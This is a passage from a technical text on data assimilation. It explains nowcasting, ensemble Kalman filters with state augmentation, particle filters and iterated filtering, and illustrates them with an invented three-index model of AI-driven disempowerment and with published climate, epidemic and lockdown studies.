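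Skipping a missing value is safe only if the gap has nothing to do with what the value would have been. A gap caused by a budget dispute in Congress roughly meets this condition. But if an AI company stopped publishing studies of its users because the results had become embarrassing, the gap would be evidence, and a filter that ignored it would produce estimates that are too optimistic.

### The ragged edge of the AI-era indicators

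The three main indicators in the running example stood as follows in early December 2026. The labor share dates follow the Bureau of Labor Statistics calendar and its usual timing, and the lobbying dates follow the filing deadlines.

| Indicator | Latest period covered | Next release | Index it updates directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Q3 2026, first published November 5 | Revision on December 8, then Q4 in early February | e (economy) |
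| Lobbying reports | Q3 2026, due in October | Q4, in late January | p (politics), very imprecisely |
| Survey of AI use | 2026 | 2027 | c (culture), imprecisely |

The December revision would only correct an old reading of e. The other releases would update all three indices, because their forecast errors are correlated. Suppose the fourth-quarter forecasts are e = 0.030, p = 0.050 and c = 0.020, with error standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The error correlations are 0.3 between e and p, 0.3 between p and c, and 0.2 between e and c.

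The modeler has converted the lobbying data into a reading of p with an error of 0.06, and the survey into a reading of c with an error of 0.05. The labor share follows the earlier rule, y = 54 − 50e, with an error of 0.5 points. All the numbers are invented, and all three readings describe the fourth quarter to keep the arithmetic short.

| Release, in order | Forecast | Published | News | Change in e | Change in p | Change in c |
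|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, as a reading of p | 0.050 | 0.110 | +0.060 | +0.0024 | +0.0120 | +0.0048 |
| Labor share | 52.38% | 52.00% | −0.38 points | +0.0061 | +0.0022 | +0.0022 |
| AI use, as a reading of c | 0.027 | 0.047 | +0.020 | +0.0001 | +0.0012 | +0.0076 |

Before the lobbying reports arrived, the model's forecast of the labor share was 52.5%. The reports raised the estimate of e, which lowered the forecast to 52.38% and left less news in the labor share when it arrived. If the labor share had arrived first, its news would have been −0.5 points and it would have raised e by 0.0080. The final estimates would be the same in either order, but the share of the revision attributed to each indicator would differ.

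Together, the three releases reduce the standard deviation of e from 0.020 to 0.009, but that of p only from 0.030 to 0.026. A nowcast would therefore be much more precise about the economy than about politics.

### Why a good nowcast does not identify the couplings

A nowcast can be accurate even if the model has the causes wrong. Suppose a boom in AI investment lowers the labor share, pays for more lobbying and exposes more people to AI products. A factor model with one hidden factor, the boom, could nowcast all three indicators well even if lost economic influence had no effect on politics (k2 = 0).

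The equation for the factors can look as though it contains couplings, but its numbers depend on how the modeler labels the factors. Take two factors with independent shocks of equal size:

f1(t) = 0.9 f1(t−1) + shock

f2(t) = 0.5 f2(t−1) + shock

Neither affects the other. Now define s = (f1 + f2)/√2 and d = (f1 − f2)/√2, and adjust the loadings to match. The same model becomes

s(t) = 0.7 s(t−1) + 0.2 d(t−1) + shock

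d(t) = 0.2 s(t−1) + 0.7 d(t−1) + shock

Now each factor seems to drive the other with a strength of 0.2. Both versions give identical nowcasts, so no amount of data on the indicators can determine whether the coupling is 0.2 or zero.

The three-index model rules out this relabeling by fixing which indicator measures which index. But the worked example assumed the filter's correlations, and in practice they would come partly from couplings the modeler had guessed. If k2 were really zero and the modeler had set it to 0.08, a low labor share would still raise the estimate of p. To correct k2, the filter has to estimate it along with e, p and c, and the data have to include changes in politics that a common cause can't explain equally well.

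## Estimating couplings with an ensemble Kalman filter

A modeler can estimate a coupling by adding it to the state, as with the bias in the labor share. This technique is called state augmentation. The state of the three-index model then consists of e, p, c, k1, k2 and k3. No indicator measures k2 directly, but data on politics can correct it because runs with different values of k2 produce different forecasts of p.

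Each coupling also needs its own equation. The simplest is k2(t+1) = k2(t), which means k2 changes only when an observation arrives. *Estimating Model Parameters with Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation* (Ruiz, Pulido and Miyoshi, 2013) points out that a parameter with almost no effect on the observations may still have a large effect on something nobody observes. In the three-index model, k3 could be such a parameter because it acts on culture, which has poor indicators.

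### The algorithm

Augmentation makes even a linear model nonlinear, because k2 × e is now a product of two unknowns. The ordinary Kalman filter can't handle this exactly. The ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994, gets an approximate answer by estimating the covariances from many model runs. It only requires that the modeler can run the model, so the same code can correct three equations or a simulated city. With N runs and an indicator of p, the steps are:

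1. **Draw.** Give each run i its own starting state and couplings, at random from the prior.
2. **Run forward.** Advance every run to the date of the next observation, with its own process noise: p_i = 0.9 p_i(old) + k2_i e_i + noise_i.
3. **Compute covariances.** cov(k2, p) is the sum of (k2_i − mean k2)(p_i − mean p) over all runs, divided by N − 1. The variance of p comes from the same formula with p in both places.
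4. **Update.** The gain for k2 is K = cov(k2, p) / (var(p) + R), where R is the variance of the observation error. Each run's coupling becomes k2_i + K (y_i − p_i), where y_i is the published figure plus a random draw from the observation error. Every other element of the state changes in the same way, using its own covariance with p.
5. **Repeat** from the updated runs when the next figure comes out.

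With several indicators, the gain becomes a matrix, K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹. Here P is the covariance matrix of the augmented state, H is the observation operator in matrix form, and R is now the covariance matrix of the observation errors. After each update, the average of the runs is the estimate, and their spread measures the estimate's uncertainty.

### Updating k2 by hand

With one indicator and one unknown coupling, the update is short enough to do on paper. Suppose e is exactly 0.5 and last year's p was exactly 0.20. The prior for k2 is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, process noise adds a variance of 0.0004 to the forecast, and the observation error is 0.03. The new reading of p is 0.27.

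forecast of p = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.23

cov(k2, p) = 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125

var(p) = 0.5² × 0.05² + 0.0004 = 0.001025

gain for k2 = 0.00125 / (0.001025 + 0.03²) = 0.65

new k2 = 0.10 + 0.65 × (0.27 − 0.23) = 0.126

new variance of k2 = 0.05² − 0.65 × 0.00125 = 0.00169

The standard deviation of k2 therefore falls from 0.05 to 0.041. The same reading raises the estimate of p from 0.23 to 0.251. If e were still 0.5 a year later, another reading would reduce the standard deviation of k2 to 0.031.

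If k1 and k3 both equal 0.10, the loop gain is above 1 whenever k2 is above 0.10. The reading raises the probability of this from 50% to about 74%. That is a large change for an innovation of only 0.9 standard deviations, and it depends on assuming that k1 and k3 are known exactly. If each instead has a best guess of 0.10 and a 90% range from 0.05 to 0.20, on a logarithmic scale, the same reading raises the probability only from about 46% to about 61%.

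The example also makes k2 easier to estimate by setting e to 0.5, which means that people have already lost half their economic influence. With e at 0.03, the value in the earlier nowcasting example, k2 would have almost no effect on the forecast of p. Its correlation with p would fall from 0.78 to 0.07, and the gain would fall to 0.06. An innovation of the same size would then raise k2 by only 0.002 and the probability of a self-reinforcing loop from 50% to 52%. The information in a reading grows with the square of e, so one year of data at 0.5 gives as much information as about 280 years at 0.03. This is a problem for early warning, because the data provide little information about the coupling until much of the damage has happened.

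### Perturbed and deterministic updates

Each run adds a different random error to the single published figure so that the spread of k2 across runs includes the observation's own error. If every run used exactly 0.27, the standard deviation of k2 would be 0.036 instead of 0.041. Ward, Evans and Malleson (2016), in *Dynamic calibration of agent-based models using data assimilation*, call the perturbed figures "virtual observations". For example, a run with k2 = 0.05 and no process noise forecasts p = 0.205. If its virtual observation is 0.29, its k2 rises to 0.105. A run with k2 = 0.15 forecasts 0.255, and a virtual observation of 0.25 lowers its k2 slightly, to 0.147.

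Deterministic versions avoid the random draws. They first move the average of the runs with the full gain of 0.65. They then adjust each run's distance from the average by just enough to give the correct spread. In one common version, this second adjustment uses a smaller gain, here 0.39:

new deviation of k2_i = old deviation of k2_i − 0.39 × deviation of p_i

The resulting standard deviation is again 0.041. Random draws add sampling noise, so deterministic versions have an advantage when the modeler can run the model only a few dozen times. The choice hardly matters with thousands of runs of a small model. Ruiz and colleagues use a deterministic version in their experiments, as do some influenza forecasters.

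### False correlations in small ensembles

The coupling k3 determines how strongly politics affects culture, so it can't affect this year's p. Its true correlation with p is zero, but ten runs would typically show a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative, by chance. The update would then move k3 by about 0.011 and reduce its standard deviation by about 3%. Twenty such updates would cut the standard deviation from 0.05 to about 0.027, even if the observations contained no information about k3.

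The usual remedy in weather forecasting is localization, which multiplies each covariance by a factor that shrinks with distance, so that a temperature reading in Paris doesn't change the estimated wind over Peru. Societal indices have no obvious distances between them, and k2 applies to the whole society. Ruiz and colleagues describe two ways to handle such global parameters. Some modelers estimate the parameter separately at each location and average the results. Others don't use localization for the parameters, which worked well in one study.

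Ait-El-Fquih and Hoteit (2026), in *A Structurally Localized Ensemble Kalman Filtering Approach*, call most localization ad hoc and say it needs demanding manual tuning. Their alternative divides the state into small groups and treats the groups as independent after each update. That would be a poor choice here if k2 and k3 were in different groups, because data can determine the product of two couplings while leaving each uncertain, and independent groups can't represent the resulting dependence between them.

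For the three-index model, it's easier to use more runs. Chance correlations shrink roughly with the square root of the number of runs, to about 0.10 with 100 runs and 0.01 with 10,000, and a laptop can do 10,000 runs of three equations in seconds. A modeler can also set to zero any covariance that the equations rule out, such as the one between k3 and this year's p. Large agent-based models are harder because a single run can take hours. *Dynamical Low-Rank Ensemble Kalman filter for State/Parameter estimation* (Nobile, Riffaud and Trigo Trindade, 2026) presents a method that reduces the computation needed for state augmentation in very large systems, but the method can't make up for a lack of political data.

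### Overconfidence and collapse

Small ensembles also tend to underestimate uncertainty, and the error compounds. If the spread is too narrow, the gain is too low, so the next observation has too little effect even when it is far from the forecast. Eventually, new data have almost no effect. *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026), which concerns fluids heated from below, describes this problem and reports that a remedy called inflation was unavoidable.

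Inflation pushes the runs apart by multiplying each run's distance from the average by a number slightly above 1. With a factor of 1.05, the standard deviation of k2 would rise from 0.041 to 0.043. Parameters need inflation more than the rest of the state does, because process noise widens the spread of p every year, while the equation k2(t+1) = k2(t) adds no spread to k2.

Too much inflation throws away information. *Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation for Material Model Characterization in High-Velocity Impact* (2025) uses a version that restores 70% of the spread lost in each update. In the worked example, this would raise the standard deviation of k2 from 0.041 back to 0.047. Losing that much information may be reasonable in an experiment with plenty of measurements, but it is a serious loss when there is only one political reading a year.

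Even with this inflation, the parameter ensemble in the impact study could collapse before reaching the correct values if the first guess was very wrong. The researchers therefore added "parameter rejuvenation", which widens the parameter spread again only if it has collapsed and the filter shows signs of inconsistency. A societal model would probably benefit more from this rule than from constant inflation, because the rule preserves the little information gained from the data as long as the forecasts remain consistent with new observations.

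### Limits and curves

Parameters, like the indices, can have natural limits. Ruiz and colleagues mention two common solutions. One is to estimate the logarithm of a parameter that can't be negative, such as a damping rate. The other is to use a hyperbolic tangent function to stretch a limited range over the whole number line. The second suits k2 better because the range can include negative values, such as −0.1 to 0.4.

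Curved relationships cause errors even without limits. Annan, Lunt and colleagues (2005) demonstrate this in *Parameter estimation in an atmospheric GCM using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* with the model y = x + 0.02x². The prior for x is 30 ± 10 and the observation of y is 12 ± 1, so the correct answer is x = 10.0 ± 0.7. A single Kalman update gives 13 ± 1.3, even with 10,000 runs. Putting 13 back into the model gives y = 16.4, far from the observed 12.

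The error arises because the update fits a straight line to a curved relationship and then takes one large step along it. Annan and colleagues take many small steps instead and rerun the model after each. Each step reuses the same data with a larger error variance. Two copies of a reading with doubled error variance contain exactly as much information as the original, so the data aren't counted twice. With 100 runs, their method converged on the correct answer from two different starting points. A societal modeler could do the same by rerunning the model over the historical record. For distributions with two peaks or a very long tail, a particle filter is usually a better choice, though it needs many more runs.

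### Tests in climate models

Climate modelers had mixed results with state augmentation at first. Annan and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Gennady Kivman in which the ensemble Kalman filter did poorly on the Lorenz model, three equations with chaotic behavior. Annan and Hargreaves (2004), in *Efficient parameter estimation for a highly chaotic system*, succeeded on the same model by fitting its long-run statistics instead of its exact path. This approach doesn't transfer well to disempowerment, because AI-driven change is a single, short transition without the stable averages that climate modelers can compare with decades of weather.

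Annan and colleagues then applied the approach to a simplified global atmosphere model. Of its 29 adjustable parameters, they chose the five that most affected temperature and rainfall, and used 64 runs. They first tried to recover known parameter values from data the model had produced. Three of the five converged clearly, and one was consistent with the true value but still drifting. The fifth, which controlled when rain clouds form, stayed essentially unknown when each cycle covered only one year. The data had more than 8,000 points but only two kinds of measurement, temperature and rainfall. A modeler with thousands of figures on AI lobbying and none on policy outcomes would have a similar problem.

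With data based on real observations, the tuned parameters reduced the typical mismatch by about 35%. But two parameters moved toward values that made the model unstable, so the researchers had to constrain them with priors. The model's rainfall remained inaccurate whatever the parameter values. Switching off the convection scheme entirely improved it, so the fault was in the equations and tuning could not have fixed it. The researchers also scaled up the error statistics by a "somewhat arbitrary" factor of 20, because fitting the data too closely made the ensemble collapse.

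Ruiz and colleagues estimated three convection parameters while tracking the weather, again with artificial data. All three started from wrong values and reached the true ones in less than 20 days, or 80 updates. By a rough count, each update used 33,000 readings. Eighty quarterly updates of a societal model would take 20 years, with only a handful of readings each time.

In a second experiment, the true parameters rose and fell over an 80-day cycle, and the estimates followed with a delay. When the parameters changed six times as fast, the filter failed to track them. Ruiz and colleagues call their tests "over optimistic" because the three parameters were the model's only source of error.

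### Tests in simulated cities

Social systems are a harder test. Ward and colleagues began with a model of people entering and leaving a building, using artificial data and 100 runs. The filter estimated the arrival and departure rates from a noisy count of the people inside. By the end, both true rates were more than two standard deviations from their estimates. But the estimated ratio of the rates, which determines the average number of people inside, was about 200, close to the true value of 203.5.

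A filter could likewise get the loop gain roughly right while producing wrong estimates of k2 and k3 with narrow error bars. Its results might be good enough to tell whether the loop reinforces itself, but they would mislead a government that wanted to know which link to cut.

Ward and colleagues then used real hourly counts from a camera on a shopping street in Leeds, England. Their model simulated shoppers and workers coming into town and going home. They trained it on 30 weekdays in 2011, tested it on 30 weekdays in 2012, and compared the filter's forecasts with very simple ones.

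| Forecast | Root-mean-square error (people per hour) |
|---|---|
| Filter with 10 runs | 1,141 |
| Historical average for that hour | 565 |
| Filter with 100 runs | 549 |
| Same as the previous hour | 519 |
| Filter with 1,000 runs | 457 |
| Same as that hour the day before | 436 |
| Same as that hour the week before | 330 |

Even with 1,000 runs, the filter did worse than copying last week's figure. Ward and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair because the simple forecasts use history that their model doesn't use. This is a reasonable objection, but a societal model should still beat "same as last year" before anyone trusts its couplings. In an earlier version of the Leeds model, the walking and shopping parameters had so little effect on the simulated counts that the data couldn't constrain them, so the fitted values weren't evidence of how people behave.

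Cocucci, Pulido and colleagues (2021) applied the perturbed-observation filter to COVID-19 in *Inference in Epidemiological Agent-Based Models Using Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation*. A Kalman filter can't average "infected" and "recovered", so they updated the number of people in each category and neighborhood. They then relabeled just enough simulated people to match the new totals. The random behavior of the simulated people made the runs differ enough that the filter needed no inflation.

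In a test with 30,000 simulated people and 100 runs, the average number of daily contacts fell steadily, and the filter estimated it from reported cases and deaths. The estimates followed the decline after an initial delay and were closest to the truth at the peak of the epidemic. They became more uncertain after about day 300, when few people were still catching the disease, because, as with k2 when e is small, the strength of a process can be estimated from data only while the process has a visible effect.

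Cocucci and colleagues also gave the filter a false description of household sizes, with too many large households. Disease then spread too easily inside the simulated homes, and the filter compensated by lowering its estimate of daily contacts. Next, they used real data from the 15 communes of Buenos Aires, with 400 runs of 300,000 simulated people each. The estimated contact rate rose and fell with the city's epidemic waves. But the researchers had held the other parameters fixed, so a fall in cases due to face masks would also have lowered the estimated contact rate. When they tried to estimate several parameters with similar effects, the data weren't enough to tell them apart. If k2 were the only coupling a modeler allowed to change, its estimate would likewise reflect other influences on politics.

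*Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (Liang, Hauck and colleagues, 2026) drops both the bell curve and state augmentation. Its method is related to the one used in AI image generators but has no trained neural network. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the forecasts and the new data, until it has a corrected set of epidemic totals. It then averages the parameter values across runs, giving more weight to runs whose forecasts were close to the corrected totals. The filter treats this average as though it were a direct observation of the parameters.

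The first test had 4,000 simulated people in 100 blocks. Each block had its own transmission and recovery rates, giving 200 unknown parameters. The filter used 100 runs and received counts with 10% noise for 30 time steps. A version that corrected only the totals followed the epidemic well until the data stopped, then its forecasts quickly got worse. The version that also corrected the parameters kept forecasting citywide totals accurately, although its errors in individual blocks grew. A second test, with about 6,000 simulated people on a real map of Toronto, had similar results.

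Liang and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ensemble Kalman filter that also estimates parameters, so their tests don't show which is better. Their method resets the spread of the parameter values at each step according to a schedule the modeler chooses, so the spread is a poor measure of uncertainty. A modeler couldn't use it to calculate a probability like the 74% in the worked example.

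Ruiz and colleagues found that, in forecasts of up to 15 days, wrong parameters reduced accuracy mainly by distorting the estimate of the current weather. Using the correct parameters for the forecast itself helped less. The three-index model behaves more like the epidemic. If e stays at 0.5, an error of 0.02 in today's p shrinks to 0.007 after ten years, but an error of 0.02 in k2 adds a new error to p every year, for a total of 0.065 by then.

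## Particle filters and iterated filtering for thresholds and short records

An ensemble Kalman filter describes its runs by their mean and covariance. That works if the runs form one cluster, but a tipping point can split them into two. In an invented example, political influence has a tipping point at p = 0.3. Below it, p moves a fifth of the way toward 0.1 each year, because elections and courts still restore what people lose. Above it, elections and courts no longer do this, and p moves a fifth of the way toward 0.8 each year. If half the runs start just below 0.3 and half just above, ten years later half are near 0.12, half are near 0.75, and none are near the mean of 0.43.

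Then a reading of 0.43 arrives, with an error of 0.3. It fits both groups equally well, so each should keep its probability of 50%. But the ensemble Kalman filter pulls every run about halfway toward its virtual observation. Nearly half of the lower runs move above the tipping point, while hardly any of the upper runs fall below it. About 71% of all runs are now above it, and the next forecast will send them toward 0.8, making the outlook much worse than the reading justifies.

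The model of lockdown policies in 2020 splits this way. In most runs, lockdowns spread to nearly every country within the month. But if too few countries locked down on their own, the others had no similar country to copy, and mass adoption never started. Random shocks can also move a system from one group to the other, as in a two-valley test system in *Variational Bayesian identification and prediction of stochastic nonlinear dynamic causal models*.

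The three-index model has no such tipping point, and runs with a loop gain just above 1 stay close to runs with a gain just below 1 for a decade. The problem would appear if a modeler added a threshold like Sahoo's threshold of irreversibility.

### The particle filter

A particle filter leaves each run where it is and changes how much the run counts. *Fast Monte-Carlo* (2026) traces the method to papers by Gordon and colleagues in 1993 and Kitagawa in 1996. Each particle is one model run with its own state and parameters, and the basic version repeats three steps:

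1. Simulate. Advance every particle to the date of the next observation, with its own process noise.
2. Weight. Calculate how probable the published figure would be if that particle were right. Divide these likelihoods by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Resample. Draw a new set of particles of the same size, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. Particles with large weights usually get several copies, and those with small weights usually disappear.

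Take the situation from the Kalman example, with e at 0.5, last year's p at 0.20 and a new reading of 0.27. Four particles have k2 values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Four random draws would represent process noise badly, so it's simpler to add its variance to that of the observation error, which gives 0.0004 + 0.0009 = 0.0013. Then

weight ∝ exp(−(0.27 − forecast)² / (2 × 0.0013))

| k2 | Forecast of p | Weight | Copies after resampling |
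|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.37 | 1 |

The weighted average of k2 is 0.151, compared with 0.146 from a Kalman update starting from the same mean and variance. The last column comes from systematic resampling, which lays the weights end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the particles at evenly spaced points, here 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the first point had been slightly higher, the particle with k2 = 0.20 would have got two copies and the one with k2 = 0.15 only one.

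The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 3.3, compared with 4 if the four weights were equal and 1 if a single particle had all the weight.

### Degeneracy

A particle filter degenerates when a few particles hold nearly all the weight, which is more likely when the data are more precise or the model is larger. If the combined standard deviation in the example were 0.005 instead of 0.036, the effective sample size would be only 1.2. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) states that the number of particles needed to avoid degeneracy often grows exponentially with the model's dimensions.

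Resampling can permanently eliminate values of a fixed parameter. Two copies of a particle soon have different values of p, because each receives its own process noise, but they keep the same value of k2. In the example, k2 = 0.05 has disappeared, and it won't come back even if the next ten readings all favor it.

The loss happens even without informative data. If 1,000 particles with different values of k2 always had equal weights, random resampling alone would leave about 160 distinct values after ten rounds and 90 after twenty. Informative data speed up the loss, and Tang and Malleson expect all particles to share one parameter value after a few updates. Many modelers slow the loss, without stopping it, by resampling only when the effective sample size falls below some threshold, such as half the number of particles.

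The remedy that takes the least computation is jittering, which adds a little random noise to each particle's parameters. Noise alone would widen their spread at every step, so Jane Liu and Mike West proposed in 2001 to first pull the values toward their mean just enough to offset this, which keeps the mean and variance the same on average. With a typical setting, each particle's k2 moves 0.5% of the way to the mean and then receives noise a tenth as large as the standard deviation of k2.

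Liu and West's method may still change the shape of the distribution. If the data mainly determine the product of k2 and k3, the pairs that fit lie on a curve, such as 0.05 and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, or 0.20 and 0.05. Each pair has a product of 0.01, but their average has a product of 0.014, so pulling the pairs toward the average moves them off the curve. Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Inference for dynamic and latent variable models via iterated, perturbed Bayes maps*, tested the method on a problem with a similar curved ridge. At a setting that Liu and West recommend, eight repeated runs agreed closely but were all badly biased. Much smaller perturbations removed most of the bias but made the runs disagree. Taking logarithms of k2 and k3 would straighten the curve but rule out negative couplings.

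Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo (particle MCMC), which Christophe Andrieu, Arnaud Doucet and Roman Holenstein introduced in 2010, avoids this bias. It proposes new parameters and runs a particle filter over the whole record. The average unnormalized weight at each observation estimates that observation's likelihood, and the product of these averages estimates the likelihood of the record. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing its estimated likelihood and prior with those of the current parameters. After enough proposals, the accepted values follow the correct posterior, however few particles each filter has.

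Particle MCMC can need a very large number of simulated steps. *Bayesian Estimation of Agent-Based Models via Adaptive Particle Markov Chain Monte Carlo* points out that errors in the estimated likelihood also affect how often the algorithm accepts a proposal. When Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues applied particle MCMC to a cholera model, it had not converged after 18 billion steps. The three-index model needs far less computation. Running 10,000 proposals with 1,000 particles over 20 years takes 200 million steps, each with three short equations, and a laptop can do this in minutes.

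Particle MCMC has to start again when a new figure comes out. Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos (2011), in *SMC^2*, built a sequential version by nesting one particle filter inside another. Each outer particle is a parameter set with its own inner filter for the state. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm reweights each parameter set using the likelihood estimated by its inner filter. If the effective sample size gets too low, the algorithm resamples the parameter sets and moves each one with a particle MCMC step, which restores distinct values without distorting the posterior.

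These moves use the entire record, so each takes more computation as the record grows, although they also become rarer. Chopin and colleagues therefore call their method sequential but not on-line, and suspect that no general method can keep both its error and its computing time constant. A societal model updated four times a year leaves plenty of time to reprocess the entire record, unlike a robot that needs an answer every millisecond.

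### Iterated filtering

A modeler who only wants the best-fitting parameters can use a particle filter in a simpler way. The likelihood is hard to compute because it has to average over all the histories that could have produced the data. With three hidden indices and 20 years, this average is an integral in 60 dimensions. *Iterated filtering methods for Markov process epidemic models* (2017) explains that such integrals rarely have an exact solution.

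Ionides, Bretó and King (2006), in *Inference for nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare particle filtering with fixed parameters to natural selection without mutation. Their solution was to add the mutation and then gradually take it away. The 2015 version, which is simpler and works better, goes as follows:

1. Start with a swarm of particles whose parameters cover a wide range.
2. Run a particle filter through the whole record, changing every particle's parameters slightly at random before each observation.
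3. Start the next pass from the parameters that survived, and make the random changes smaller.
4. Repeat, for example 100 times, until the swarm has closed in on one set of values.

Each pass multiplies the weight of a parameter value by its likelihood. In the four-particle example, without resampling or random changes, ten passes over the same reading would give k2 = 0.20 a weight of 62% and 0.15 a weight of 38%. After 100 passes, 0.20 would have 99%. The value that fits perfectly is 0.18, which a swarm can reach only if random changes create new values.

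The filter has counted one reading 100 times, so that 99% is not the probability that k2 is 0.20. Iterated filtering does not produce a posterior, and the prior influences only where the search begins. It also has to reprocess the whole record whenever a new figure arrives. Its estimate approaches the maximum-likelihood value, and the modeler has to calculate the uncertainty separately.

In return, iterated filtering can handle difficult models. On the curved-ridge problem, nearly all of 30 searches with the 2015 version ended in the region of highest likelihood, while none with the 2006 version came close. On the cholera model, each search took 600 million simulated steps, a thirtieth of the number particle MCMC had used without success. A few of the 100 searches still failed, so Ionides and colleagues recommend searching from many starting points. According to *Informing policy via dynamic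 models*, a study of cholera in Haiti, iterated filtering is the only approach that has effectively maximized the likelihood of general nonlinear models using simulation alone.

### Cholera in Bengal

The method's first real test used monthly cholera deaths in Dhaka from 1891 to 1940. People catch cholera from one another and from bacteria in the water, and nobody had recorded which route caused each death. Ionides and colleagues estimated, with 99% confidence, that the water caused 29 to 83 infections per million inhabitants a month.

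Several combinations of parameters fitted about equally well, so they had treated two parameters as known to make the problem easier. One was how long people stay immune after an infection, which they set at ten years in their simulated test. King, Ionides and colleagues later estimated it in *Inapparent infections and cholera dynamics*, from the same records for Dhaka and 25 other districts. They estimated that immunity in Dhaka lasted between 2 and 12 weeks, whereas researchers had generally believed that it lasted 3 to 10 years.

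The new model fitted far better than its best predecessor, and it explained why epidemics stopped so suddenly, with huge numbers of people having mild infections and becoming briefly immune. King and colleagues fitted one version in which people with mild infections also spread the disease and another in which they hardly did, but the data on deaths did not clearly favor either.

So even 600 monthly observations left an important mechanism uncertain, and a parameter that looked safe to fix was probably wrong by a factor of more than 40. Fixing k1 and k3 to get a narrow interval for k2 carries a similar risk, because the interval covers only the uncertainty that the modeler has allowed for.

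### Financial markets and lockdowns

Agent-based models of financial markets also have hidden states. *Estimation of agent-based models using sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Lux, 2018) examines two models in which traders' moods drive speculation. Because only prices are observed, it uses a particle filter to estimate the likelihood. It then estimates the parameters and the history of moods together, and compares how well the two models fit real price data. A societal modeler could compare two versions of the feedback loop in the same way, though with far less data.

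Some researchers do not think the extra computation is worthwhile. *Co-existence of Trend and Value in Financial Markets* (2018) treats an asset's fundamental value as the hidden state and uses data going back to 1800. It applies an ordinary Kalman filter to the linear version of its model and an unscented Kalman filter, which handles moderate curvature with a few well-chosen model runs, to the nonlinear version.

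The lockdown model is closer to politics. Each of its 164 countries compares itself with the 18 most similar countries already in lockdown, based on income, democracy and location, and locks down if they are similar enough. With 1,000 particles and an update every fifth day of March 2020, the filter reduced the squared error in the number of countries in lockdown by 10% to 40% during the critical phase, from March 10 to 20, and by up to 75% late in the month. About 500 particles were enough for a reliable improvement, but a filter with 64 sometimes did worse than the unfiltered model.

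The filter hardly helped to identify which countries would lock down. In the critical phase, no run got much more than 60% of countries right, so the filter had no good runs to select. The researchers had already fitted the parameters to the same month, and the filter corrected only the countries' status. The study shows that a particle filter can keep a political model close to the data, but it didn't test whether a filter can estimate a coupling.

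It also weighted runs by a score rather than a likelihood, apparently the square of the share of countries each run got right. This favors a run that got 60% right over one that got 50% right by a factor of only 1.44. Under a likelihood that gave each country an independent 60% chance of matching, the factor would be about 770, and a few runs would get nearly all the weight. The score prevents this collapse, but the spread of the surviving runs no longer measures probability.

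### What ten or twenty readings can determine

A likelihood profile shows how much the data contribute to an estimate. The modeler fixes k2 at one value, finds the best-fitting values of the other unknown parameters, and records the log-likelihood. Repeating this for a range of k2 values produces a curve. The k2 values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

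Suppose that e is known and rises by 0.01 a year from 0.45, and that everything else is as in the earlier example. Politics also has a push of its own, v, from causes unrelated to the economy, such as a long decline in trust:

p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + k2 e(t) + v

This model is linear once k2 is fixed, so an ordinary Kalman filter can calculate the likelihood exactly. A nonlinear model would need iterated filtering at each point of the curve. The table uses an assumed best-fitting k2 of 0.18 and shows how much lower the likelihood is at other values.

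| k2 | Ten readings, v known | Ten readings, v unknown | Twenty readings, v unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.8 | 0.21 | 2.15 |
| 0.05 | 44.2 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 0.15 | 2.4 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With v known, ten yearly readings put k2 between 0.15 and 0.21. With v unknown, the interval runs from −0.36 to 0.72, which includes every plausible value. Twenty readings narrow it to between 0.01 and 0.35. That is just enough to show that the coupling exists, but not whether it is above 0.10, where the loop would feed itself if k1 and k3 were both 0.10.

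Not knowing v widens the interval so much because a constant push has almost the same effect as a coupling to an economy that barely changes. Only the rise in e distinguishes the two, so the interval would be exactly as wide if e had risen from 0 to 0.09. The earlier result that information grows with the square of e therefore holds only if we know what else is moving politics.

When the profile is this flat, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Suppose two modelers have priors for k2 centered at 0.10 and 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If v is unknown, their estimates are 0.103 and 0.054 after ten readings, and 0.120 and 0.082 after twenty. Even after twenty readings of the same data, one modeler thinks the loop probably feeds itself and the other thinks it probably doesn't. The prior supplies 97% of the information after ten readings and 75% after twenty. If both modelers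 knew v, they would nearly agree after ten readings, with estimates of 0.174 and 0.171.

### Choosing a filter

For a large agent-based model, the ensemble Kalman filter is usually the only computationally feasible choice. It also suits a model whose forecasts form a single cluster, which is easy to check by plotting them before each update. For a small model, a particle filter is safer if the forecasts form two groups or if the state consists of either/or choices, such as whether a country has passed a law.

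The three-index model is small enough to run either method. With so few data, it would be a mistake to rely on iterated filtering alone, because a maximum-likelihood estimate ignores the prior, which may contain most of the available information. SMC² uses the prior and also estimates how probable the data are under each model, which helps in comparing different arrangements of the couplings. Iterated filtering is still worth running alongside it to draw the likelihood profiles, which let readers see how much of the posterior came from the experts. If k2 drifts over the years, the model includes random changes to it, and an ordinary particle filter is then much less likely to lose its variety of k2 values.

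Modelers can also combine the two families. *Inference and control of the nosocomial transmission of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* fits an agent-based model of a hospital infection by iterated filtering, but uses an ensemble Kalman filter for each pass through the data. The researchers first checked that this method could recover known parameters from simulated outbreaks. For a societal model too large for a particle filter, this combination is probably the best available compromise, as long as the model's forecasts don't form two separate clusters.

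## Tracking couplings that change over time

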